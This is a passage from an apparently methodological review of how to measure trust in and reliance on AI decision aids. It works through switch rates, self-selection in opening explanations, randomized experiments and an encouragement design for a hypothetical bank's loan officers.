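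To calculate the switch rate, the bank would need to record a first judgement before showing the prediction. This is now standard in research, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants to decide alone and then let them revise. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched. Researchers divide the number of switches by different totals. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch rate as a share of all decisions, which would give Ana 12 percent, while *Adjust for Trust* counts only decisions where the person and the AI first disagreed, which gives 40 percent.

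The switch rate is a better measure of reliance than the acceptance rate, but it misses some reliance. If Ana is only slightly inclined to decline an applicant and the system also says "decline", she may rely on the prediction without changing her answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measure because nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. Asking for a first judgement may also make people less willing to change their answer, because they have just committed to it.

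The switch rate also does not show whether someone relies on the system appropriately. Suppose the system was right in 18 of Ana's 30 disagreements and wrong in 12. If all 12 of her switches were among the 18, she followed two thirds of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. If she switched six times in each group, she followed a third of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice. Her switch rate is 40 percent in both cases. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculate separate rates for correct and wrong advice.

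### How stated trust compares with behavior

Even a perfect measure of reliance might not show how much people trust an AI. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026), 360 people judged whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. They first practiced on five mushrooms with explanations of the AI's predictions, and half of the participants could change a mushroom's features to see how the prediction changed. For each of 20 more mushrooms, they then either answered themselves or delegated the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction. A correct answer earned 15 points, and a wrong one lost 10 or 25, depending on the group.

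By the end, most participants said they tended to trust the AI, but they had delegated only 35 percent of the decisions. They got 44.8 percent of their own answers wrong, compared with about 20 percent for the AI. At those error rates, someone facing the larger penalty would lose about 3 points per mushroom by answering alone and gain about 7 by delegating. Nearly nine in ten participants said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms.

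The researchers call delegation "demonstrated trust" and the questionnaire answers "perceived trust", and conclude that the two are fundamentally different. Delegating is a stricter test than accepting a prediction on a screen, because participants had to commit before seeing what the AI predicted. Someone can also generally trust an AI that is right four times out of five and still want to make some of the decisions. But the link between the two measures was very weak. In the published analysis, how much people delegated accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in the trust they reported afterwards.

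*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer link. In the study, 218 people read the CVs of six job applicants, saw an algorithm's rating of each one, and then rated from 0 to 100 how well each applicant fitted a position. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were about 40 percent too low. Half of the participants also saw bar charts of what had counted for and against each applicant. People who reported more trust stayed closer to the algorithm's ratings. The correlation between trust and distance from those ratings was −.52, so trust accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in distance.

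Some of this link could be agreement rather than reliance, because the researchers didn't ask participants for their own rating before showing them the algorithm's. A participant who already thought an applicant was weak would have found a low rating unsurprising, trusted it, and given a similar one without being influenced by it. The researchers did ask participants whether they had expected each of the algorithm's ratings. Taking these answers into account shrinks the link between trust and distance from −.52 to about −.19, based on a rough calculation from the published correlations.

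When the algorithm's rating was wrong, people who saw an explanation stayed closer to that rating than people who didn't, but the two groups reported almost exactly the same trust. This result was exploratory, but the researchers assigned the explanations at random, so the groups' own opinions of the applicants should have been similar on average. The explanations therefore probably did increase reliance. If the bank added explanations and its officers then followed wrong predictions more closely, a manager might mistake this for growing trust when the officers' attitude hadn't changed.

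People's first opinions can matter more to their final decisions than their trust in an AI does. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recorded participants' decisions before and after a conversation with an AI. The final decision was linked more strongly to the first decision (.48 on a common scale) than to trust in the AI's competence (.21). Other kinds of trust had no clear link with the final decision.

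### When trust and switching move together

The strongest evidence that trust and behavior are related comes from *Adjust for Trust*. Participants worked through 30 problems, either science questions or, for a group of doctors, diagnoses based on written symptoms. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its answer if they had reported higher trust after the previous problem, with correlations from .80 to .95.

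The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers grouped all decisions by trust level, calculated the switch rate at each level, and correlated those rates with trust. This produced correlations of .80 to .95, but averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so they don't show that trust nearly determines each decision. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30 percent at a trust level of 0 to 70 percent at a level of 10, and that people report every level equally often. The switch rates then lie on a straight line and have a correlation of 1 with trust, while the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about .25.

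Pooling everyone's decisions also mixes differences between people with changes within one person, and the pooled figures don't show how much each contributed.

The researchers also tried to estimate trust from a record of the interaction, as the bank's analyst wants to do. They tested five methods, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right and how confident it had been. The best method's estimates correlated at .51 with the trust people reported, which means they explained about 26 percent of the variation. None of the methods was good at detecting moments of especially high or low trust. They didn't use whether people had opened explanations, which might have helped a little. But the bank's log doesn't record whether each prediction was right, which the methods did use, or whether the person's first answer was right, which one of them also used.

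### Relying on a system without trusting it

People may rely on a system because they are busy. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated tasks at once. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, and they saw a prompt suggesting it when their performance slipped. The software logged all of this, and the researchers measured trust with one questionnaire beforehand and another after each trial.

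Neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but the type of task did. They switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources, but in only 25 of 68 for communications. They also followed prompts more often when they felt busier, rating their workload at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. With only 17 aviators, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. Still, the workload result shows how logged acceptances could rise without any rise in trust. If loan officers accept more predictions on days with long queues, they may just have less time to disagree.

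Self-confidence also affects reliance. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports experiments in which people's use of automation depended on how their trust in it compared with their confidence in themselves. An officer might rate her trust in the system at 6 out of 10 and her own judgement at 4, while a colleague rates the system at 8 and himself at 9. He trusts the system more than she does, but she has more reason to rely on it. The mushroom experiment may have worked in a similar way, if participants overestimated the accuracy of their own answers.

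The way a system presents its predictions can also affect how willing people are to rely on it. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated what they would earn. More detailed estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust in it was low. Drivers only reported their willingness, so the study doesn't show what they did, but it suggests that people can distinguish between trusting a tool and being ready to use it.

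An employer can also leave people little choice but to accept predictions. If the bank began to require a manager's signature for every override and acceptance rose from 75 to 90 percent within a week, the new rule would be a far more likely cause than a sudden increase in trust. An analyst who saw only the monthly totals and didn't know about the rule couldn't tell which had caused the rise.

### When officers choose which explanations to open

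Opening rates have similar problems. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people who trusted the search results more spent less time on them but clicked more. Trusting people would therefore appear to consult the results less if an analyst measured time spent, but more if the analyst counted clicks.

Even with an agreed measure, the answer depends on which cases the analyst compares. Suppose Dana is very engaged with the system and opens 60 explanations in 100 applications, while Eric opens 20:

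| | Dana | Eric |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after opening | 45 of 60 (75 percent) | 10 of 20 (50 percent) |
| Accepted without opening | 38 of 40 (95 percent) | 56 of 80 (70 percent) |
| Accepted in total | 83 of 100 | 66 of 100 |

Dana opens more explanations than Eric and accepts 17 more predictions, which suggests that explanations increase acceptance. But each of them accepts predictions 20 percentage points less often after opening an explanation, which suggests the opposite. Combining their cases shrinks the gap to about 10 points. Together they accepted 55 of 80 predictions (69 percent) after opening an explanation and 94 of 120 (78 percent) without opening one.

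All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, but none shows what effect opening an explanation has. Dana may accept more predictions than Eric because she thinks more highly of the system, or because she gets easier applications. Both may also open explanations mainly when a prediction looks doubtful, as people often seem to do. If so, they would accept fewer of those predictions whether or not they read the explanation.

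To find the effect for Dana, the analyst would need to know how many of those 60 predictions she would have accepted if she had left the explanations closed. Call this share *x*. The 20-point gap then splits into two parts:

*75 − 95 = (75 − x) + (x − 95)*

The part *75 − x* is the effect of opening the explanations. The part *x − 95* is self-selection, the difference between the cases she opened and the cases she didn't. Several values of *x* are plausible:

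| Share of the 60 she would have accepted unopened | Effect of opening | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | −20 points | 0 |
| 75 percent | 0 | −20 points |
| 60 percent | +15 points | −35 points |

In the last row, explanations make Dana considerably more willing to accept predictions. The log still shows a negative gap because, without explanations, she would have accepted only 60 percent of the predictions whose explanations she opens. Perhaps she opens an explanation when a risk is unexpectedly high, learns about two missed payments and is often persuaded, though she still accepts these predictions less often than ones that looked right from the start.

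The log never records *x*, because Dana can't both open an explanation and leave it closed for the same application. The log is consistent with any *x* from 0 to 100 percent, so the effect could be anything from +75 to −25 points. Logging 10,000 applications in the same way would make the 75 and 95 percent figures very precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Randomizing which explanations are easy to open can help, because it makes some openings independent of Dana's doubts.

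### When behavior changes trust

Trust can be a result of what people do as well as a cause. Patton describes an early suggestion by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automation. Sheridan suggested that depending on a machine makes people trust it more because they want to trust what they depend on. If this is right, officers who accept predictions because they are busy could later come to trust the system. The bank would then find that officers with high acceptance rates report more trust, even though the acceptance came first.

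Abbaspour Onari and colleagues found that participants who delegated more decisions to the AI reported slightly more trust in it afterwards. The researchers suggest that trust grew because people saw the AI make few mistakes. But their analysis linking delegation to later trust didn't account for how much participants trusted the AI before they started delegating. People who already trusted it more could have delegated more and then reported the same trust again.

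At a bank, officers' decisions also affect what they can learn about the system. Suppose the system accurately estimates a 31 percent risk of default for many applicants and rates them all "decline" because the bank's limit is lower. An officer who accepts these ratings never finds out whether the applicants would have repaid. A colleague who overrides them will see about 69 percent of the loans repaid, and may conclude that the system is usually wrong even though its estimates were accurate. Overriding the ratings would then have lowered his trust, even if both officers had started with the same opinion of the system.

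### Changes over weeks and months

Most logs cover a long period, which creates further problems. The simplest is that people who have seen more predictions have had more chances to open explanations. Suppose a new officer has seen 100 predictions and opened 30 explanations, while a colleague who has used the system for a year has seen 1,200 and opened 120. The experienced officer has opened more explanations in total, but at a rate of 10 percent rather than 30 percent. If people tend to trust the system more as they gain experience, total openings will rise with trust while the opening rate falls.

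Dividing by the number of opportunities removes part of this problem. *Toward Personalized XAI*, the study of students who received hints from tutoring software, used eye tracking to measure how long students looked at explanations per hint received. The average was 38.5 seconds, but individual students ranged from less than one second to 140. Rates still depend on when the researcher measures them. These students usually opened their first explanation at the first or second hint, so a short study may mostly capture early curiosity. A fairer comparison at the bank would use each officer's first 100 predictions.

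People also learn what they can skip. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) followed 12 people who used an AI writing workflow over several weeks. At first they explored it to understand how it worked. Once familiar with it, they could anticipate its output and decided more quickly which steps to skip. Loan officers could likewise learn when to skip explanations, whether or not they trust the system.

A falling opening rate can therefore result from settled trust, settled distrust or familiarity. Knowing which explanations people stop opening would help tell these apart. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), users could correct the simpler judgements on which a model based its prediction. They made fewer corrections over time, but in the experiment with laypeople, corrections declined only where the model's judgements were right and stayed at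 about two per case where they were wrong. This looks more like learning when to step in than like boredom, which would have reduced corrections in both cases. The bank could make the same comparison only for predictions it later found to be wrong.

Averages can also change because some users leave. Haddad and colleagues found that users of the research tool Asta who clicked links were more likely to return. They also found that 62.3 percent of users came back after a report that an automated judge had rated as high quality, compared with 54.7 percent after a low-quality one. The people still in such a log after several months are not a random sample of those who started.

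Suppose 100 people start using an optional prediction tool. Sixty of them rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and open 20 percent of explanations, and the other 40 rate it at 2 and open 50 percent. Nobody ever changes, but most of the distrustful users stop using the tool:

| | At the start | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 60 | 54 |
| Distrustful users | 40 | 10 |
| Average trust (out of 7) | 3.8 | 4.5 |
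| Average opening rate | 32 percent | 25 percent |

Nobody's trust or behavior changed, but trust appears to have risen as openings fell, so an analyst might conclude that people check less as they learn to trust the tool. The analyst could avoid this mistake by comparing the 64 remaining users with their own earlier records, which would show no change. Loan officers usually can't stop using the bank's system, but they can transfer to other work or find ways around it.

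### Following the same people

Comparing people with themselves is the main advantage of repeated measures. In a common method, the analyst calculates each officer's usual opening rate and then separates the differences between officers' usual rates from each officer's departures from her own. Let *m* be an officer's usual rate, and let *x* now be 1 for an application where she opened the explanation and 0 where she didn't. The analyst can then estimate

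*chance of acceptance = constant + B × m + W × (x − m)*

*B* describes differences between officers, and *W* differences within one officer's cases. For Dana and Eric, *B* is .425, because a 40-point difference in opening rates goes with a 17-point difference in acceptance. *W* is −.20, the 20-point drop in acceptance that both officers show. A model with only one number for the effect of opening would generally blend *B* and *W*, even if it included a different starting level for each officer.

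The same method works for trust if the bank asks about it often enough. A yearly questionnaire can't show whether an officer trusted one prediction less than another. *Adjust for Trust* asked after every problem and found no sign that repeating the question changed how much people relied on the AI. Hunsicker and colleagues asked after every applicant. Loan officers would probably tire of answering that often, but they might answer after a random selection of applications.

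Comparing an officer's own records over time rules out stable traits as an explanation, but not busy days, software updates or the system's recent mistakes. Suppose the system makes an obvious error on Monday. On Tuesday the officer opens more explanations, and on Wednesday she reports less trust than usual. The openings came before the report of low trust, but Monday's error could have caused both. Adjusting for her trust rating from Monday evening would help, but probably not completely, because a single rating measures her trust imprecisely.

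No published study appears to have recorded both when people opened explanations and how much they trusted the AI over weeks or months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and Raees and Papangelis likewise say that how reliance develops over time is under-explored.

A few studies have followed trust for longer. Chen and colleagues measured their gig drivers' trust over repeated use of the scheduling tool, and found that trust depended on how accurate the drivers thought the tool's earnings estimates were. *Open Questions* also describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they knew it was imperfect. These studies show that trust changes with experience, but they don't show whether people open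 more or fewer explanations as their trust changes.

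## Experiments that can show whether explanations cause trust

Researchers can remove self-selection by randomly choosing who sees an explanation. The two groups should then have similar doubts, curiosity and workloads on average. If they behave differently, and the difference is too large to be chance, the explanations caused it. Most of these experiments display the explanation automatically, so measuring the effect of opening one requires a different kind of experiment.

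### When chance decides who sees an explanation

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues report an experiment with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student diagnosed 15 real cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students estimated the probability of each diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised their estimates. The payment rule rewarded estimates close to the truth, so students could expect to earn the most by reporting what they believed. The advice was right 73.4 percent of the time, and whether it came with an explanation was random.

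Explanations made the students' diagnoses 4.3 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, the students gained overall:

*0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points*

The paper gives the net gain as 3.2 points, but that appears to be the benefit before subtracting the harm. By the same arithmetic, these explanations would have done more harm than good if the AI had been right less than about 52 percent of the time.

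Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was, based on how far they moved their probabilities. For example, a student who thinks two diagnoses equally likely and moves to 88 percent after the advice is treating the AI as 88 percent accurate. With explanations, the students acted as if the AI were 88.2 percent accurate when it was right and 79.2 percent accurate when it was wrong, both higher than its real accuracy. The students also underestimated by 23 percent how persuasive the explained advice would be, which is a reason not to rely on loan officers' own reports of whether explanations influence them.

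*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports similar results. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right for three quarters of the cars. Half of the participants also saw written explanations. Explanations raised adherence to correct advice by nearly five percentage points. People overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

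People with explanations made about 3 points more correct decisions. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because they found no clear difference between the effects on following correct and wrong advice. Following the advice more often is enough to produce the gain, since most of the advice was correct.

Participants gave only one answer per car, after seeing the advice, so these rates measure agreement with it. Because explanations were assigned at random, both groups should have chosen the advised answer about equally often without seeing the advice. The rise of nearly five points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the explanations increased reliance, although it doesn't show which individual decisions they changed.

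In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, each of the 308 participants saw right and wrong answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. They agreed with the model this often:

| What the model gave | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 percent | 78.2 percent |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 percent | 82.8 percent |
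| Answer and sources | 73.4 percent | 68.2 percent |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 percent | 76.9 percent |

Explanations on their own raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. (The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people given only an answer agreed more with the wrong ones.)

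These explanations persuaded people of wrong answers, which isn't surprising given how the researchers produced them. They told a language model that an answer was correct and asked it why, even when the answer was false, and the model wrote fluent justifications either way. The sources were real web pages and mostly accurate, so they could contradict the model. Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When the model was right and gave no sources, 71.4 percent said they would probably ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, compared with 28.2 percent after an answer with an explanation.

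Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. However, the contradictions arose by accident, and the researchers didn't randomly assign them to questions, so participants may just have known more about those three questions.

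All three experiments suggest that explanations make people follow an AI more often, at least partly by making its advice more convincing in general. If the bank showed written explanations with every prediction, its officers would probably accept more predictions, including some wrong ones.

### Effects on stated trust

Officers could accept more predictions without trusting the system more, so separate experiments are needed to test whether explanations raise trust ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain an AI's predictions. Some of the charts came with an explanation written by a language model. People gave higher trust ratings when they had the text. If the changes in their ratings followed a bell curve, about 65 percent of the participants trusted the AI more with the text than without it.

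The researchers attribute 0.239 of the 0.255-point rise in trust to people feeling that they understood the charts better, which is different from actually understanding them better. But they randomly assigned only the texts, not the feeling of understanding. If a well-written text gave people a better impression of everything on the screen, their ratings of understanding and trust would have risen together and the analysis would have looked the same.

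Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked 121 American clinicians to diagnose strep throat from photographs and case notes. For the first four cases, the clinicians had the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms. For the next four, each clinician had an AI's diagnosis and either statistics on the AI's accuracy, a chart of the features that counted for and against the diagnosis, or examples of similar cases. Clinicians who saw the feature chart rated their trust in the AI at 4.62 out of 7, compared with an average of 4.95 for the Centor score.

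The lower ratings don't show that explanations lower trust, because every clinician saw the AI with one of the additions. Gomez and colleagues attribute the ratings to the comparison between an unfamiliar AI and a checklist that clinicians have used for years and that professional bodies endorse. The study randomized only which addition each clinician saw, and trust didn't differ significantly between those three groups.

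Clinicians who saw the feature chart said they trusted the AI less than the Centor score, yet they agreed with the AI in 63 percent of cases, while clinicians agreed with the Centor score in only 42 percent. They also checked more often, recommending a laboratory test for 51 percent of the patients who didn't have strep throat, compared with 30 percent when using the Centor score. The difference in agreement may partly come from the presentation, because the AI gave a plain positive or negative and the Centor score gave only a low probability.

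### Why the results differ

Reviews of this research often report mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies of clinicians published up to March 2023. Five reported that explanations raised trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation.

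We learn little from counting studies this way, because many didn't measure the effect of an explanation. One of the five favorable studies asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. In another, 70 percent of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. Khanna's students misjudged how much explained advice would sway them, and physicians may be no better at judging this. One of the studies that found no effect involved only two physicians. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

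Researchers also mean different things by trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that some use reliance as a stand-in for trust and others use questionnaires. These two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for the clinicians who agreed with the AI but trusted it less, so studies can disagree without any of them being wrong.

The format of an explanation and the reader's experience with AI also matter. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people with AI experience who saw a bar chart switched to the AI's answer 53 percent of the time when it was right and 59 percent when it was wrong. Experienced people who saw a written text switched much less often when it was wrong. For experienced users, explanations would therefore have looked helpful in a study that used only texts, but slightly harmful in one that used only bar charts. These comparisons split the participants into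 small groups, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

An explanation may also have little effect when people already rely heavily on the AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to change. For a rejected loan application, the explanation might be that the system would have approved a smaller amount. Explanations that gave a range of such values increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, but only when participants could see all the facts of the case. When the researchers hid important facts, participants relied on the AI most of the time, with or without an explanation.

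It is still unclear why explanations raise trust when they do. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention two possibilities: people may understand the system better, or they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable. Officers must open an explanation to gain understanding from it, but they can notice the link without opening it.

### Offering an explanation and opening one

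As an experiment, the bank could give a "why?" link to a random half of its officers. If officers with the link accepted 72 percent of predictions and the others accepted 70 percent, the two-point difference would be the effect of *offering* explanations.

The 2-point rise in acceptance is the effect of offering explanations, not of opening them. If the officers opened only a quarter of the explanations offered, and the link had no effect when they didn't open it, then the whole rise came from a quarter of the applications. Opening an explanation would have raised acceptance in those cases by 8 points. The effect of offering is smaller because it averages in the cases where nobody looked.

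Displaying every explanation automatically wouldn't measure the effect of choosing to open one, because it would include people who didn't want an explanation and may ignore it or react differently from someone who went looking. Ordering officers to open explanations wouldn't measure it either, because an officer who clicks under instruction is different from one who clicks because she wants to know.

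### The encouragement design

An encouragement design avoids this problem. Researchers let officers choose whether to open explanations, but randomly make them easier to open for some applications than for others. Because the assignment is random, any difference in acceptance between the two groups of applications has to come from the difference in access.

For example, the bank could put the explanation one click away for half of the applications and three clicks away for the rest. With one click, officers open 50 percent of the explanations and accept 73 percent of the predictions. With three clicks, they open 20 percent and accept 70 percent. The estimated effect of opening is the difference in acceptance divided by the difference in opening:

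*(73 − 70) / (50 − 20) = 3 / 30 = 0.10*

So opening an explanation raised the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points in the cases where easier access led an officer to open it. Statisticians call this the Wald estimate.

The division makes sense once the applications are sorted by what the officer would do. She would open 20 percent of the explanations even at three clicks, and would leave 50 percent closed even at one. In the remaining 30 percent, she opens the explanation only if it is one click away. The acceptance rates in this table are invented, but they fit the totals:

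| What the officer does | Share of applications | Accepted, three clicks | Accepted, one click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the explanation either way | 20 percent | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| Opens it only with one click | 30 percent | 60 percent | 70 percent |
| Leaves it closed either way | 50 percent | 82 percent | 82 percent |
| All applications | 100 percent | 70 percent | 73 percent |

Easier access changes nothing in the first and third rows, so the three-point rise in the total must come from the second row, which contains 30 percent of the applications. The rise within that row is therefore 10 points (3 divided by 0.30).

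In this example, opening an explanation raises acceptance by 10 points wherever the access made a difference, but an analyst with an ordinary log would conclude that it lowers acceptance by 18 points. Among the one-click applications, the officers accepted 64 percent of the predictions whose explanations they opened and 82 percent of the others. They mostly open explanations for predictions that they would have been less likely to accept anyway.

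The estimate does not cover the 20 percent of cases where officers open the explanation regardless. Those may well be the cases where they have the strongest doubts, and an explanation could have a larger or smaller effect there. The bank also cannot identify the cases to which the estimate applies, because when an officer opens a one-click explanation, nobody knows whether she would have made three clicks for it. These limits matter little to a designer deciding whether to make the link easier to reach, because the experiment measures the effect in the cases that decision would change.

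The same formula works for trust, but the bank would have to randomize officers rather than applications, because each officer has one general opinion of the system. If officers with one-click access rated their trust 0.15 points higher on average, the estimated effect of opening all of the explanations rather than none would be 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 points, assuming each additional opening adds about the same amount.

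### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The bank must assign easy access to explanations at random. If it gave one-click links only to its newest branch, the estimate would mix the effect of easy access with other differences between branches.

Easier access must also substantially change how often officers open explanations, because the estimate is divided by that change, and dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. With 10,000 applications in each group, the estimate of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With 1,000 in each, the margin would be about 13 points, so the true effect could be zero. If easier access had raised the opening rate by only 5 points instead of 30, even 10,000 applications per group would leave a margin of about 25 points.

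These margins are optimistic because they assume that every application is independent. If the bank randomizes officers, the number of officers matters more than the number of applications. Suppose officers' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by 10 points. Two groups of 20 officers would then differ by three points or more about a third of the time by chance. The bank could reduce this problem by comparing each officer's acceptance rate during the experiment with her rate before it.

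Randomizing applications avoids that problem, but what an officer learns from one application can affect her decisions on others. An officer who opens an explanation on Monday may learn that the system weighs missed payments heavily, and remember this on Tuesday when the explanation is three clicks away. Her Tuesday decision then depends partly on Monday's easy access, which makes her decisions on the two sets of applications more alike than they should be.

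The method also assumes that nobody opens an explanation less often because it is easier to reach. A few officers might, for instance if they mistake a prominent link for an advertisement, but most people open explanations more often when they are easier to reach.

The critical assumption is that easier access affects acceptance only by leading more officers to open explanations. That assumption fails if merely seeing the link reassures officers. For example, the one-click version might put a large "why?" button next to the prediction, while the three-click version hides the explanation in a menu. Some officers may accept a prediction without pressing the button, because its presence makes them think the system has reasons. If this accounted for two of the three points, opening explanations would account for only one, and the true effect would be 1 / 30, or about 3 points instead of 10. If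 it accounted for all three, opening explanations would have no effect.

Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust in a chatbot's answers, mostly without anyone checking the citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because the model gave no sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Most participants in that experiment never clicked a link.

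The same experiment allows a rough test, because half of the model's answers came without links. When the model was wrong and gave links, participants clicked a link in a quarter of cases. They answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time when they clicked and 24.2 percent when they didn't. When the model was wrong and gave no links, they answered correctly 19.5 percent of the time.

If links work only through clicks, people in the cases where nobody clicked would have been right just as often without links, 24.2 percent of the time. Overall accuracy without links was 19.5 percent, so people in the other quarter of cases would have been right only about 5 percent of the time without them. That is hard to believe of people careful enough to click. The samples are small enough that the true figure for this quarter could be about 20 percent, so this is only weak evidence that the links affected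 some people who never clicked them, in this case by making them less willing to accept a wrong answer.

The bank can make the assumption more plausible by using the same visible link in both versions, so that officers see the same screen until they click. In one version the link opens the explanation directly, and in the other officers must first go through two menus. The extra menus could still irritate officers or take time away from the applicant's documents, so the bank should also look for a group of applications, perhaps very simple ones, where easier access didn't lead officers to open more explanations. If acceptance rose there too, something other than opening the explanations must have caused the increase.

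### Two experiments that come close

Mao's comparison of the same financial system with and without hypertext links comes closest to an encouragement design in this literature. *The effects of contextualized access to knowledge on judgement* (Mao and Benbasat, 2001), a journal article apparently based on the same experiment, reports that people with links requested more of the deeper explanations and made more accurate judgements. If the system's analysis was sound, their judgements would also have been closer to it.

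This study made access easier, logged an increase in requests and found a change in judgement, which are the main elements of the method. If people were randomly assigned to the versions, it shows that easier access improved their judgements. Dividing the change in judgement by the increase in requests would be risky, however, because the links changed more than the number of requests. With links, 42 percent of the deeper explanations people requested were about how the system had reached a conclusion, compared with about 28 percent without links. People with links also made about 37 percent of their requests for deeper explanations while still forming a judgement.

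So the links affected which explanations people read, and probably when they read them. Either change could have improved their judgements without their reading more explanations in total. Mao also measured trust in the system with a questionnaire, but the dissertation's abstract reports no effect on trust. With only 55 participants, the experiment could easily have missed one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included on-demand explanations in an experiment on healthy eating. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or making their own choice. The researchers expected these obstacles to make people think harder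 before accepting the suggestion.

The obstacles seem to have made people less likely to follow bad suggestions. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 percent of the time if they faced one of the obstacles. Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 without an obstacle and 3.72 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly.

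The on-demand version can't show the effect of opening an explanation, because the button revealed the AI's suggestion along with the explanation. Someone who never clicked had no suggestion to follow or reject. A click meant a person wanted advice, whereas a loan officer who clicks "why?" has already seen the prediction. Researchers could adapt the experiment by always showing the suggestion, putting only the explanation behind the button, and making the explanation easier to open for a random half of the participants.

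### The data an adequate study would need

The bank could test whether opening explanations builds trust by randomly giving half of its officers one-click access to them and the other half three-click access for a few months. Both groups would see the same link. The software would have to record every click, every application on which the link appeared, and which version it was, which is more than the usual access log records.

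The officers would also need to give a first judgement before seeing the prediction, so the bank could calculate a switch rate as well as an acceptance rate. The software could prompt them for this judgement on a random fifth of applications. If officers accepted predictions about equally often with and without the prompt, it probably hadn't changed their behavior much.

The bank would also need fictitious applications for which it knows the system's prediction is wrong. These are the only cases in which it can be certain of an error, and they allow it to calculate the effect of opening an explanation separately for right and wrong predictions. If opening an explanation raised acceptance by 10 points for both, the explanations would be making officers more likely to accept predictions without helping them tell right from wrong ones. If it raised acceptance of correct predictions by 10 points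 and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 15, officers would be relying on the system more appropriately, even though their overall acceptance rate might hardly change.

Trust has to be measured separately, with a questionnaire before the experiment and again at the end. If the groups are random, the final ratings are enough for an unbiased estimate, but the earlier ones make it more precise by accounting for how much each officer trusted the system to begin with. They would also show whether officers who already trusted the system later opened more explanations. Ratings of predictions on a few randomly chosen applications would help to separate an officer's general opinion of the system from her opinion of a particular case.

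Finally, the study needs attention checks. After a small random sample of openings, the software could ask which factor the explanation had listed first. Suppose the answers suggest that officers read 60 percent of the extra explanations that one-click access led them to open. Easier access then raised opening by 30 percentage points but reading by only 18. If an unread explanation has no effect, the estimated effect of reading one is 3 / 18, or about 17 percentage points, compared with 10 for opening one.
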